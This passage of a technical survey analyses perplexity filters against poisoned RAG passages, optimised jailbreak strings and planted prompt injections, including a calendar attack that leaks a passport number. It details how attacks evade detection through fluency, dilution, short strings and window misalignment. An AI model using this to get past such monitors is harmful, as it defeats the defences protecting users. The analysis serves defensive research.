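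Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ADMIT*, found the same reversal in an attack on automated fact-checking. The fact-checker retrieves passages about a claim, and a language model decides whether they support or refute it. The attacker collects web evidence on the claim, or has a language model write some, then asks a model for a short passage that argues the other way. If the passage doesn't convince a stand-in fact-checker, the model revises it. Many of the finished passages imitate news reports or official statements.

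Wu and colleagues tested perplexity by combining one poisoned passage for each claim with the nine most relevant clean ones. This gave 100 poisoned and 900 clean passages for each of four collections. They report an AUC of 0.23. At the threshold they describe, the filter flagged over 60% of the clean passages and caught fewer than 20% of the poisoned ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested user-generated web text, such as Reddit posts. They took 300 search snippets with a short promotional text added and 300 clean snippets of matching length. The average GPT-2 score was 3.51 for the clean snippets (standard deviation 0.45) and 3.29 for the poisoned ones (standard deviation 0.28). They call these values perplexity, but they are almost certainly log-perplexity, which would make the perplexities about 33 and 27.

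Clean text surrounds the added text in these snippets, so averaging affects their scores too, but in the opposite direction. The attacker's sentence lowers the score because it is more predictable than the post it is attached to.

The paper reports an AUROC of 0.675 for this score, 0.615 for a score based on how highly GPT-2 ranks each token, and 0.650 for Binoculars, which detects machine-written text by comparing the outputs of two models. All three are above 0.5, although the poisoned snippets have the lower mean on every score. The figures make sense if the calculation treated low scores as suspicious. If the scores are normally distributed, the published means and standard deviations give AUROCs of 0.66, 0.61 and 0.65 for a rule that flags low scores, very close to the reported values. The usual rule, which flags high scores, would have an AUROC of about 0.33 for GPT-2 perplexity.

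### Flagging low scores instead

If poisoned text scores lower than clean text, a filter could flag low scores instead of high ones. Reversing the rule turns an AUC of $A$ into $1-A$, which gives 0.803 for the soft-failure documents on FiQA and 0.77 for Wu and colleagues' passages. Both are better than many results for the usual rule. Filter designers don't always consider this. For example, *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) treats low values of one of its perplexity scores as a sign of benign text.

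*Beyond Explicit Refusals* rejects the reversed rule, arguing that it would penalise the most reliable legitimate passages. But the paper does not measure reliability, and low perplexity only shows that a passage is predictable. A stronger objection is the number of clean passages the rule would remove.

From Wu and colleagues' figures, we can estimate that reversing the rule at the threshold they describe would catch more than 80% of the poisoned passages but also flag up to 40% of the clean ones. Each claim in their test comes with one poisoned passage and nine clean ones, so a fact-checker using this filter could lose an average of up to 3.6 of its nine genuine passages per claim.

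The snippets in Zhang and colleagues show a further difficulty. The poisoned scores are lower on average, but they are also less spread out, so the lowest scores of all mostly belong to clean text. The same assumption of normally distributed scores gives these estimates for GPT-2 log-perplexity:

| Rule | Clean snippets flagged | Poisoned snippets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Flag scores above 4.25 | 5% | less than 0.1% |
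| Flag scores below 2.77 | 5% | about 3% |
| Flag scores below 3.53 | about 51% | 80% |
| Flag scores between 2.8 and 3.8 | about 68% | about 93% |

At an FPR of 5%, the reversed rule does worse than picking snippets at random, which would catch 5% of the poisoned ones. Its AUROC is still 0.675 because AUROC averages over all thresholds, and the rule beats random selection only where the FPR is already high. Flagging both very high and very low scores wouldn't help, since the poisoned snippets are concentrated in the middle. A rule that flags middle scores, like the last one in the table, catches most of them but also removes two thirds of the clean text.

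Detection may be easier on FiQA, because clean financial posts differ more from the poisoned documents. Even there, the poisoned document scores higher than the clean one in 19.7% of pairs. If all the poisoned documents had about the same score, a reversed rule that caught them would also flag about a fifth of the clean ones. With five retrieved passages, it would remove about one clean passage per question.

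The operator would also need to know which direction to use. On HotpotQA, the reversed rule would have an AUC of only 0.240 against the same attack that it detects best on FiQA. The right direction can also differ between attacks on the same collection. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, which plants instructions in documents, scored 100 of its poisoned FiQA documents with GPT-2 and found a mean perplexity of 154.1, more than three times the clean mean. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, which used a different scoring model, the poisoned FiQA documents have a lower mean than the clean ones. An operator who reversed the filter to catch these soft-failure documents would probably miss most of the documents with planted instructions.

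Legitimate authors also use language models. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that about 5% of English Wikipedia articles contain AI-generated text. A rule that flags predictable prose will tend to flag those articles even when they are accurate, and its false positives will rise as more people write with language models.

### Scores credited to a tokeniser

Some of these results have a gap in their method. Zou and colleagues write that they calculated perplexity with "the cl100k_base model" from OpenAI's tiktoken software. Wu and colleagues also name cl100k_base but call it a tokeniser. *GraphRAG under Fire* calls it a "model" and cites an earlier paper for the choice.

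Wu and colleagues use the correct term. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) lists cl100k_base as an encoding, a scheme for converting text into tokens. OpenAI's documentation for tiktoken describes the software as a tokeniser for use with OpenAI's models.

A tokeniser supplies the token count $n$ in the perplexity formula, but the token probabilities have to come from a language model. None of the three papers names one in its account of the test. The PoisonedRAG preprint describes how the scores were produced only in the sentence naming cl100k_base.

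One of at least two possible explanations is that the researchers may have obtained probabilities from an OpenAI model that uses this encoding and reported only the encoding's name. The scores would then be valid perplexities, but nobody could reproduce them without knowing the model.

The other possibility is that the calculation used how often each token occurs and ignored the text before it. Such a score ignores word order, so a sentence and a scrambled version of it would get almost the same value. It would do little to detect the garbled openings that PoisonedRAG produces when the attacker has access to the retriever, because many of them are common words in a senseless order. That would be consistent with the finding that these passages were only slightly easier to detect than the fluent ones. It would also make the test weak evidence of how a real perplexity filter would perform. The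 papers neither confirm nor rule out that the researchers did this.

Until their scoring models are known, the AUC of 0.23, the figures from *GraphRAG under Fire* and the PoisonedRAG curves are weak evidence about any particular filter. The case against whole-text perplexity doesn't depend on them. *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, which used Llama-2-7B for scoring, and Zhang and colleagues, who used GPT-2, both found that fluent poisoned text could score lower than clean text. Those two tests cover only two attacks, and neither includes passages with a garbled opening followed by clean prose. The PoisonedRAG test does, and repeating it with a named scoring model would show how much of its result comes from averaging.

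## Scoring a text window by window

A windowed filter computes the perplexity of each short stretch of a text and scores the whole text by the highest value, so clean prose elsewhere can't offset a garbled stretch. The filter works only if the improbable tokens are close together. It also needs a higher threshold than a whole-text filter, because even clean text has some stretches with high perplexity.

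### The algorithm

Let $\ell_i=-\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$ be the negative log probability of token $i$. The filter computes this value for every token, cuts the text into windows $W_1,W_2,\dots$ of $w$ tokens each, averages the values within each window, and keeps the highest average:

$$M=\max_j\;\frac{1}{w}\sum_{i\in W_j}\ell_i.$$

It flags the text if $M$ is above a threshold. The operator therefore has two settings to choose, the window length and the threshold.

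The earlier 200-token passage had a log-perplexity of 3.5 nats, with prose averaging 3 nats per token and 20 optimised tokens averaging 8. If those 20 tokens are consecutive and $w=10$, a window inside the string averages 8 nats, a perplexity of about 2,980, while windows of prose have a perplexity of around 20. These window scores would be the same in a 2,000-token passage. But if the attacker spread the 20 tokens evenly, one in every ten, each window would average $(9\times 3+8)/10=3.5$ nats, the same as the whole passage, and windowing would add no information.

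The whole-text log-perplexity is the average of the scores of equal adjacent windows, so $M$ can't be lower than that average. A windowed filter that used the whole-text threshold would flag more clean text, so it needs its own threshold, based on the highest window score in each clean text.

That threshold can be far above the average score of clean text. Suppose the tokens of clean prose average 3 nats with a standard deviation of 3 and vary independently. An average over 10 tokens then has a standard deviation of 0.95 nats. If these averages follow a normal distribution, the highest of the 20 windows in a clean 200-token passage will typically be about 4.8 nats, and an FPR of 1% requires a threshold of about 6.1. Real token scores don't fit these assumptions exactly, and differences between passages would push the threshold higher still. The garbled window at 8 nats exceeds 6.1, but a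 window half filled with garbled tokens would average only about 5.5 nats and be missed.

### Adjacent and overlapping windows

The simplest filter uses adjacent windows, each starting where the last one ends. Whether a window falls wholly inside an optimised string then depends partly on where the string starts. In the worst case, the string starts at the second token of a window. Its first $w-1$ tokens fill the rest of that window, and it needs another $w$ to fill the next. A string is therefore certain to contain a whole window only if it has at least $2w-1$ tokens. With $w=10$ the minimum is 19, so the 20-token string is just long enough.

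A 10-token string coincides with a window in only one of its ten possible alignments. If it splits evenly between two windows, each scores

$$\frac{5\times 8+5\times 3}{10}=5.5 \text{ nats},$$

a perplexity of about 245. The illustrative threshold of 6.1 would miss it. The same threshold would also miss the two alignments that put six garbled tokens in one window and four in the other, since the higher of those two windows scores 6.0.

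Overlapping windows avoid this. If a new window starts at every token, any string of at least $w$ tokens contains a whole window. If windows start every $s$ tokens, the string must have at least $w+s-1$ tokens to guarantee this. But overlap also gives a clean passage more chances to produce a high score, since 200 tokens contain 191 windows instead of 20. On the same assumptions, the threshold for an FPR of 1% would rise to at most 6.7 nats, still well below 8.

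Overlapping the windows doesn't help detect strings shorter than a window. A 5-token string fills at most half of a 10-token window, wherever the windows start, so the window scores at most 5.5 nats. Shorter windows would fit the string, but their scores are noisier. With adjacent 5-token windows, this raises the illustrative threshold to about 7.7 nats, barely below the score of the garbled tokens.

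Split strings are common in practice. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) ran adjacent windows over jailbreak prompts that end in an optimised string and recorded where the alarms fell. Their counts for Llama-2-7B include false alarms on ordinary prompts. Excluding those, about 60% of the attacks that set off the 10-token filter had an alarm in a window straddling the start of the string. The share was 37% with 5-token windows, 42% with 15-token windows and 69% with 20-token windows, so it did not rise steadily with window size. A straddling window can still catch an attack, but only if the string's tokens are improbable enough to outweigh the ordinary ones beside them.

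Papers don't always make clear which kind of window they use. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (Alazraki, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 10-token sliding window and cites *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* for the method, but that paper describes splitting the text into contiguous chunks. Even windows described as "sliding" don't always overlap. Alshaalan and Rodrigues slide their window by its full length at each step, which makes the windows adjacent.

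### Scoring windows with or without the earlier text

In the formula for $M$, each token's probability is conditioned on all the text before it, including text outside its window. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes this version, which computes a value for every token first and then averages the values within windows. The paper says to refuse the text when the highest log-likelihood exceeds the threshold, but it must mean negative log-likelihood, since predictable text has a high log-likelihood. The alternative is to split the text into windows first and run the scoring model on each window alone.

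Scores from the two versions are not interchangeable. Hugging Face measured the effect of context with a large version of GPT-2 on a Wikipedia-based test set. Scoring separate 1,024-token pieces gave a perplexity of 19.44. Overlapping the pieces, so that nearly every token had at least 512 tokens of context, lowered the perplexity to 16.44. The loss of context should matter far more in a 10-token window. If the model scores the window alone, it predicts the second token from only the first. It usually doesn't score the first token, which leaves nine values to average.

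Scoring windows alone is also slower. With the earlier text as context, the model runs once over a 200-token passage, and both adjacent and overlapping windows can reuse the token values. Without that context, the model has to process 20 adjacent windows or 191 overlapping ones. An operator who scores windows alone should at least score the clean calibration texts the same way, or most of the windows in new text may look suspicious.

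### The 2023 test on jailbreak prompts

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* compared the whole-text and windowed filters on harmful requests to chatbots. The attack was GCG, the search that Alon and Kamfonas also used. Each request ended with a 20-token string that GCG had optimised for 500 steps against two chat models, Vicuna and Guanaco. The researchers tested the strings on both models and on three others of about the same size. Each model computed the perplexity of the prompts it received.

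One filter scored whole requests, and the other scored 10-token windows. The researchers set each filter's threshold at its highest score on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests without optimised strings. They then ran both filters on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chatbot quality, to measure false positives.

| Model | Attacks that worked with no filter | Ordinary prompts passed, whole text | Ordinary prompts passed, windowed |
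|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 88.9% | 85.2% |
| Falcon | 70% | 97.3% | 96.2% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 94.3% | 83.9% |
| ChatGLM | 4% | 95.7% | 97.5% |
| MPT | 12% | 92.4% | 92.9% |
| Average | | 93.7% | 91.1% |

The windowed filter caught every attacked prompt. The whole-text filter missed 1% of the attacked prompts for ChatGLM and caught all the others.

This result gives no reason to prefer windows, because AdvBench requests are short and contain little clean text to dilute the attack. If a request has 15 tokens averaging 3 nats and the attacker adds 20 tokens averaging 8 nats, the whole prompt averages about 5.9 nats per token, a perplexity of about 350. The same string raises the average of a 200-token passage to only 3.5 nats.

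The false positives were a bigger problem. The average FPR was 6.3% for the whole-text filter and 8.9% for the windowed one, probably because AdvBench requests resemble each other much more than ordinary instructions do. The windowed filter's higher average came from Vicuna, Falcon and especially Guanaco; for the other two models, it flagged slightly fewer prompts than the whole-text filter. The researchers judged that rejecting about one ordinary request in ten would be untenable, and suggested sending flagged prompts to other defences instead of discarding them.

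### Adding low perplexity to the attack's objective

The same researchers then gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter. GCG normally minimises a loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}$, which is low when the model is likely to comply with the request. They added a second loss for perplexity:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}.$$

At $\alpha=0$ this is the original attack, and at $\alpha=1$ the search optimizes only for fluency. The experiment covered six values of $\alpha$ and measured success on 100 AdvBench requests.

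The search had difficulty meeting both goals. As $\alpha$ rose, the attack's success rate soon fell below that of requests with no added string. At $\alpha=0.1$, the largest value the paper considers workable, almost all the attacks passed the whole-text filter but only about 20% passed the windowed one. This is the paper's best evidence for using windows. An attacker can pass a whole-text filter with a few very improbable tokens still in place, if the other tokens are ordinary enough to lower the average, but a windowed filter requires every window to be below the threshold.

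Shortening the string made the attack more effective. These are the results at $\alpha=0.1$, with 10-token windows:

| Length of optimised string | Attack success, no filter | Passed the windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% |
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% |

The paper does not explain why the pass rate for 20-token strings is 17% here but 20% in the previous test. It also describes the attack at $\alpha=0.1$ as about as effective as no attack, which is hard to reconcile with the 52% success rate. Elsewhere it reports that, with no added string, Vicuna complied with 6% of harmful requests, Guanaco with 31% and Falcon with 78%, an average of 38%. Although the success rates in the table are also averages and the paper doesn't list the models they cover, the 10-token strings probably still had some effect.

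Alignment with the windows may explain part of the gap between 20 and 10 tokens. A 20-token string always contains a complete 10-token window, while a 10-token string usually straddles two. Slightly fewer 5-token strings passed than 10-token ones, although alignment alone should make them the hardest to catch, since they can fill only half a window. That five-point difference could easily be chance if each rate comes from 100 prompts. Five tokens may also give the search too little room to make the text both effective and fluent.

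The researchers also varied the window length and found that 10 tokens worked best on average across the three string lengths. An operator who doesn't know how long the attacker's string will be can't match the window length to it. In the Gemini tests on emails, windows of 20 tokens worked best.

The paper concludes that, given the optimisers available in 2023, the filter succeeds even against an attacker who knows about it. This is generous to the filter, because an attacker who can compute the same scores can generate several strings and keep one that passes. At a pass rate of 32%, this takes about three strings on average. The string must also work on the model, and the paper reports the two rates separately, so the number of strings needed to find one that does both is unknown. It could be high if the strings that pass the filter mostly fail on the model. The original attack already used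 513,000 model evaluations, and the researchers argue that a defence is worthwhile if it makes attacks require much more computation.

### Later attacks on windowed filters

Optimisers have improved since GCG, and several newer methods try to keep the added string readable. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used 1,012 attack prompts from five methods, with GCG supplying about a fifth. They matched 1,012 ordinary prompts to attacks from three of the fluent methods by whole-text perplexity, so that this score could not separate the groups. Whole-text perplexity had an AUC between 0.46 and 0.51 on the six models tested, while the best windowed filter for each model reached 0.77 to 0.91. Many of the attacks therefore still contained an unusually improbable stretch.

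A usable threshold was harder to find. Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose the threshold with the best F1 on their data, half of which was attacks. For Llama-2-7B, their figures imply that the best windowed filter caught about 83% of attacks while flagging about 42% of ordinary prompts. The best window length also differed between models: 1 token for two of them, 10 for three and 15 for the sixth.

Their own detector has no fixed windows. It keeps a running total,

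$$C_t=\max(0,\;C_{t-1}+z_t),$$

where $z_t$ is the token's score minus a typical value for the model, divided by a measure of spread. The total returns to zero on ordinary text and climbs during a sustained run of high scores, wherever the run begins, so there are no boundaries to split a string. The detector uses entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is before it sees the next token. For Llama-2-7B it had an AUC of 0.88, against 0.77 for the best windowed filter, and its figures imply an FPR of about 22%. Replacing entropy with the negative log probability of the actual token raised the AUC to 0.92. Most of the improvement therefore came from the running total and not from the choice of score.

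*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) tested overlapping windows, 10 tokens wide and one token apart, on attacks against models that detect spam or harmful text. The attack, BEAST, builds its string with a beam search, which extends several candidate strings at once and keeps the best. It raised the highest window perplexity in only 2 of 21 texts, because the other 19 already contained a window at least as surprising as any the attack affected. Average perplexity rose in 9 of the 21. The clean texts also differed so much in perplexity that any single threshold would have produced many errors. The sample is small, but because the windows overlapped, poor alignment between the windows and the attack string cannot explain the results.

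Alazraki and colleagues found a similar divide when they tested ways of cheating a language model that grades other models' answers. They set the threshold so that the filter flagged no more than 5% of honest answers. The filter missed only 4% of the answers with an optimised phrase added to the end, but it missed 93% of those with an added sentence claiming that most people would give the answer top marks, and 91% of those that a model had simply made longer. Those last two rates are close to the 95% that it would miss by flagging 5% of answers at random.

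### From prompts to retrieved passages

None of these tests used passages from a RAG corpus, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues leave retrieved text to future work. In one respect, passages suit windowed scoring better than the 2023 prompts did, because they contain more clean text, which makes dilution a larger problem. But a longer clean passage also has more windows that could exceed the threshold. If an operator sets a windowed threshold for an FPR of 1% on 200-token passages and later switches to 1,000-token chunks, the FPR rises to about 4.9%, assuming windows vary independently, even if the subject and style of the text stay the same.

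Averaging over a whole text also keeps a clean passage from being flagged for one short, unusual stretch, and scoring by window removes that protection. Suppose a clean 200-token passage contains a 10-token web address that averages 7 nats per token, while the other tokens average 3. The whole passage has a log-perplexity of 3.2, which is unremarkable, but a window covering the address scores 7, above the illustrative thresholds for 10-token windows. A corpus of web pages or technical manuals could contain many passages like this. AdvBench requests contain few such stretches, so a threshold set on them is a poor guide to how often a filter would flag documents.

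The optimised text is also in a different position. The jailbreak tests put it at the end of a prompt, whereas PoisonedRAG puts it at the start of a passage when the attacker has access to the retriever. If the passage enters the corpus as a single chunk, its garbled opening starts at a window boundary, which makes it easier to detect with adjacent windows. But the first few tokens of any passage have little context and tend to score high, so clean openings will raise the threshold. An operator could set a separate threshold for the first window, though none of these papers tested this.

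Jailbreak strings must also overcome a model's training to refuse, and in 2023 the search could rarely find fluent text that did. Most poisoned passages don't have to overcome that training, so they can be fluent throughout, which may leave no improbable stretch to detect with windowed perplexity.

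## Why windowed perplexity misses poisoned passages

Scoring each window separately keeps clean prose from diluting a garbled stretch, and windowed filters usually catch more attacks than whole-text ones. They still miss many, partly because some poisoned passages contain no improbable stretch. Many clean passages do contain one, so the threshold has to be raised to avoid flagging them. Short windows also give noisy scores, and every extra window adds another chance of a false alarm.

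### Fluent poison has no garbled stretch

A passage written entirely by a language model may contain no run of improbable tokens for a windowed filter to find. If the highest window in each poisoned passage scored about the same as the highest window in a clean one, the filter would flag both about equally often, and a threshold with a false positive rate of 1% would miss about 99% of the poisoned passages.

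An attacker may do even better than that, because text from a language model tends to be more predictable and to vary less in predictability from token to token. In the earlier illustration, clean tokens average 3 nats with a standard deviation of 3, a 200-token passage has 20 windows, and an FPR of 1% requires a threshold of about 6.1 nats. Suppose the tokens of a fluent poisoned passage average 2.5 nats with a standard deviation of 2.5. On the same assumptions of independence and normality, fewer than one poisoned passage in 10,000 would have a window above the threshold, so the filter would flag clean passages at over 100 times the rate of poisoned ones.

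A false claim contains only a few surprising tokens. A model that has learned who runs OpenAI should give "Tim Cook" a low probability where the CEO's name goes, but the name takes up only two or three tokens. If two tokens in a 10-token window average 10 nats and the other eight average 3, the window averages 4.4, well below 6.1. A true statement about an obscure person raises a window's average in the same way.

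The whole-text scores in *Beyond Explicit Refusals* are indirect evidence that fluent attacks leave no such stretch. Its poisoned Natural Questions documents had a mean perplexity of 12.2 and a standard deviation of only 2.1. In a 200-token document, a 20-token string that averaged 5 nats more per token than the rest would raise the perplexity from 12.2 to about 20, and few of the documents can have scored that high.

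*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* tested both filters on short texts that an attacker had planted in a tool library. The AI agent retrieves several tool descriptions and picks one, and the attacker wants it to pick a malicious tool. Like a PoisonedRAG passage, each malicious description has one part that gets it retrieved and another that influences the model. In one version of the attack, a language model writes both parts. In the other, a search swaps individual tokens, with a penalty for high perplexity. The researchers added seven malicious descriptions to each of two collections, so the published percentages correspond to these counts:

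| Collection | How the attacker made the text | Caught, whole text | Caught, windowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaTool | Written by a language model | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| MetaTool | Token swaps | 0 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| ToolBench | Written by a language model | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| ToolBench | Token swaps | 1 of 7 | 2 of 7 |

The windowed filter caught 5 of the 14 descriptions made by token swaps and 1 of the 14 written by a language model. The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few texts it could be chance. Even with zero caught on ToolBench, the filter could still catch up to about 35% of such descriptions in the long run.

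The windows were 5 tokens long on MetaTool and 10 on ToolBench, based on the length of the clean descriptions. On MetaTool, the windowed filter flagged none of the 199 clean descriptions. On ToolBench, it flagged about 289 of the 9,650 clean descriptions (2.99%) and caught two malicious ones.

Google's tests on Gemini 2.0 included readable and unreadable attacks on an agent that handles a user's calendar. The attacker plants text in an event, hoping the agent will copy the user's passport number into a place the attacker can read. Two of the three methods have a model rewrite the planted text in ordinary language until it works. The third adds random tokens to the end and keeps those that make the leak more likely. Without a defence, the best text from each method succeeded in more than 96% of test conversations.

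The researchers then added a perplexity filter set to a 1% false positive rate, and the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. They expected the filter to help only against the random tokens, because the other two methods produce text without sharp rises in perplexity. They mention windows when describing the filter, so the 90% figure probably applies to windowed scoring.

The 90% comes from the single most successful planted text, tried in many conversations. The filter's score for that text should hardly change from one conversation to the next, so the result shows only that an attacker could find at least one effective text that passed the filter, not the filter's miss rate across all the planted texts.

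### Clean text sets the threshold

A scoring model can't predict the digits of an unfamiliar phone number. If a tokeniser splits digits into groups of three and every group is equally likely, each token scores $\log 1000\approx 6.9$ nats. A window filled with such numbers would exceed the illustrative threshold of 6.1 even though nothing is wrong with the text. Lists of surnames, part numbers, citations with volume and page numbers, and tables that have lost their layout can also produce high-scoring windows.

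These stretches matter even if they are rare. If slightly more than 1% of the clean passages contain a window that scores 8 nats or more, the threshold for an FPR of 1% will be at least 8. The filter will then miss many garbled strings that average 8 nats, no matter how ordinary the rest of the corpus is.

The best evidence that clean text matters this much comes from *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, which tested instructions planted in the text that an application processes. The attack appends three things to an ordinary text: a fake reply ("Answer: task complete"), an order to ignore previous instructions, and a new task with its own data. The researchers used 49 combinations of seven kinds of clean text and seven injected tasks.

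Llama-2-13b-chat computed the perplexities. For each kind of clean text, the researchers set the threshold on 100 separate clean samples so that it flagged no more than 1% of them. They also used clean samples to choose the window size, but do not give the sizes. Averaged over the seven injected tasks, the miss rates were:

| Clean text the attacker added to | Missed, whole text | Missed, windowed | Windowed range over the seven injected tasks |
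|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, for spotting paraphrases | 77% | 40% | 9% to 85% |
| Sentence pairs, for testing whether one implies the other | 83% | 57% | 25% to 98% |
| News text, for summarising | 97% | 75% | 45% to 97% |
| Film review excerpts | 100% | 94% | 88% to 99% |
| Tweets | 100% | 99% | 98% to 100% |
| Text messages | 100% | 99% | 96% to 100% |
| Sentences with grammatical errors | 100% | 99% | 98% to 100% |

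On average, the windowed filter missed about 80% of poisoned passages and the whole-text filter missed 94%. Both flagged somewhat more clean text than intended, with average false positive rates of 2.0% and 1.6%, respectively. These rates are close to the 2% expected when the threshold is set so that at most one of 100 samples exceeds it.

The attacker's wording and the seven injected tasks were the same in every row, so the differences between rows come mainly from the clean text and the settings chosen from it. Tweets, text messages and sentences full of errors already contain improbable stretches, and a threshold high enough to pass them can also pass many attacks. Well-edited sentence pairs allow a lower threshold, and the windowed filter caught 60% of the attacks on the paraphrase pairs and 43% on the other pairs.

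The injected data mattered too. When the attacker added a tweet and asked whether it was hateful, the filter missed only 9% of the attacks on the paraphrase pairs, but 98% of those on sentences with grammatical errors and 99% of those on other tweets. When the attacker added edited sentence pairs instead, the filter missed at least 79% of the attacks, whatever the clean text was. So the windowed filter works when the attacker's text is rougher than the text around it.

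The paper attributes the high miss rates to the altered text still being good enough to have low perplexity. This explanation fits the edited sentence pairs, but it can't fully explain the results for the tweets, because the filter caught 91% of those additions in one setting and 1% in another.

A RAG operator faces the same problem with a mixed corpus. A single threshold for encyclopedia articles, forum posts and product manuals will depend largely on whichever has the highest-perplexity windows. Separate thresholds would help with the cleaner material, but an attacker who can choose where to publish can put the poisoned text among forum posts, where the threshold would be higher.

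### Noise in short windows

Under the same assumptions, the average of $w$ clean tokens has a standard error of $3/\sqrt{w}$ nats, which is 0.95 for 10 tokens and 0.21 for 200. A clean 10-token window can therefore score well above the usual level without any unusual content.

The next table applies this to the 200-token passage, which averages 3 nats per token. The last two columns give the highest window score when the passage also contains a garbled string averaging 8 nats per token, assuming the string starts at a window boundary.

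| Window length | Standard error | Threshold for 1% FPR | Score with a 20-token string | Score with a 5-token string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.34 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 6.1 | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 5.1 | 8.0 | 4.3 |
| 50 | 0.42 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 200 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.1 |

The 20-token string exceeds the threshold by the widest margin when the window is also 20 tokens long. Longer windows dilute it, and shorter ones need a higher threshold. The 5-token string exceeds the threshold only in 5-token windows, and barely. An attack that needs only a few odd tokens is therefore hard to catch at any window length.

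With 10-token windows, the threshold of 6.1 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 450, while the clean prose has a perplexity of about 20. The attacker's text can therefore have more than twenty times the perplexity of clean prose in every window and still pass.

The table overstates how well the filter works with the longest windows, because passages also differ from each other in subject and style, and averaging within a passage doesn't remove that difference. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the whole-text scores of clean web snippets had a standard deviation of 0.45 nats. With that spread, the threshold for a whole passage would be about 4.0 instead of 3.5, and the filter would miss most passages containing the 20-token string.

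### More windows, more false alarms

If each of the $m$ windows in a clean passage has an independent probability $p$ of exceeding the threshold, the passage's chance of a false alarm is

$$1-(1-p)^m.$$

If each window of a clean passage independently has a $p=1\%$ chance of exceeding the threshold, a passage with 20 windows has an 18% chance that at least one does, which falsely flags the passage. To keep the passage's false positive rate at 1%, each window may exceed the threshold only about 0.05% of the time. A 1,000-token passage has 100 windows of 10 tokens, which lowers the limit to about 0.01% per window.

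In real text the windows are not independent. A page with one table often has several, so high-perplexity windows tend to occur in the same passages, and each window can exceed the threshold somewhat more often than the formula allows. Calibrating on the highest window perplexity in each clean passage makes the right adjustment automatically, while using the 99th percentile of all windows pooled together causes far too many false alarms.

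Estimating such a rare event also takes a lot of clean text. A hundred clean passages with 20 windows each contain 2,000 windows, so only about one should lie above the correct threshold. One unusual phone number or misread table in the sample could then determine how much poisoned text the filter misses.

### One level for every passage

The windowed filter compares each window with a fixed threshold, not with the rest of the passage. Suppose the threshold is 6.1 nats, and a poisoned passage has an optimised opening that averages 5.5 nats, followed by prose from a language model that averages 2. The filter passes it, even though the score falls by 3.5 nats after the first few words. The same filter would flag a clean page of measurements that averages 6.5 nats, even if its score barely changed from beginning to end.

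A detector could compare parts of the passage with each other and look for a change in perplexity. This would be difficult with 10-token windows, because the difference between two independent windows has a standard error of 1.34 nats, compared with 0.95 for one window. Twenty windows also form 190 pairs, so some large differences will appear by chance. Comparing two long parts of the passage reduces both problems.

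### A test on poisoned RAG collections

*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* introduces RAGuard, a detector that compares two parts of each passage, and uses the whole-text and windowed filters as baselines. Unlike the prompt and tool tests, its test used passages from five question-answering collections. The attacker targeted 100 questions in each collection and added five poisoned passages per question. Contriever retrieved the passages, GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, and GPT-2 computed most of the perplexities. The attacker had full knowledge of the retriever, so the PoisonedRAG passages should have had optimised openings.

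The results for Natural Questions were:

| Attack | Missed, whole text | FPR, whole text | Missed, windowed | FPR, windowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 19.7% | | 13.6% |
| Planted instructions | 35.1% | 16.4% | 19.0% | 7.6% |
| Passages retrieved when a question contains a trigger | 36.2% | 15.9% | 19.7% | 8.2% |
| Jamming | 24.4% | 11.6% | 18.6% | 12.9% |
| PoisonedRAG | 40.7% | 69.7% | 29.2% | 20.4% |

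Against PoisonedRAG, the whole-text filter did worse than chance, flagging 59.3% of the poisoned passages and 69.7% of the clean ones. It did even worse on HotpotQA, where it flagged 41.3% of the poisoned passages and 70.4% of the clean ones. The windowed filter did better on both counts, but it was still poor because it flagged a fifth of the clean text.

These miss rates are much lower than the 80% average for planted instructions in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, partly because the filter flagged much more clean text. If the highest-window scores of clean and poisoned passages followed normal distributions with equal spreads, raising the threshold until the FPR fell from 20.4% to 1% would reduce the share of PoisonedRAG passages caught from 70.8% to about 17%. The true figure could be quite different, but it would be well below 70.8%.

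The paper gives neither the window length nor the rule for setting the baselines' thresholds, so other researchers can't reproduce these two columns exactly.

#### False positive rates that depend on the attack

The FPR in the table is calculated only on clean passages, yet it changes with the attack. A fixed filter scoring the same clean passages would have the same FPR for every attack. The paper does not explain the change, but its other figures may help explain it.

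Two of the five collections are extended versions of Natural Questions and MS MARCO, a large set of search questions and web passages. The researchers had a language model rewrite some of the texts, which added 5,000 entries to each collection. Without an attack, the windowed filter's FPR was 13.6% on Natural Questions and 8.0% on the extended version. If the FPR covers the whole corpus, adding 5,000 texts to 2.68 million can't explain this drop, because the rate would still round to 13.6% even if the filter flagged none of the new texts. Unless the threshold also changed, the researchers must have measured the FPR on a much smaller set, most likely the passages retrieved for the target questions. That would explain the lower rate, because text rewritten by a language model has fewer improbable stretches.

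If so, the attack changes which clean passages the filter checks. In Zou and colleagues' experiment, 96% of the PoisonedRAG passages reached the top five. At that rate, only about 20 clean passages would remain in the top five across all 100 questions. An FPR based on so few passages would be unreliable. The baselines may have checked more than five passages per question, which would leave more clean ones.

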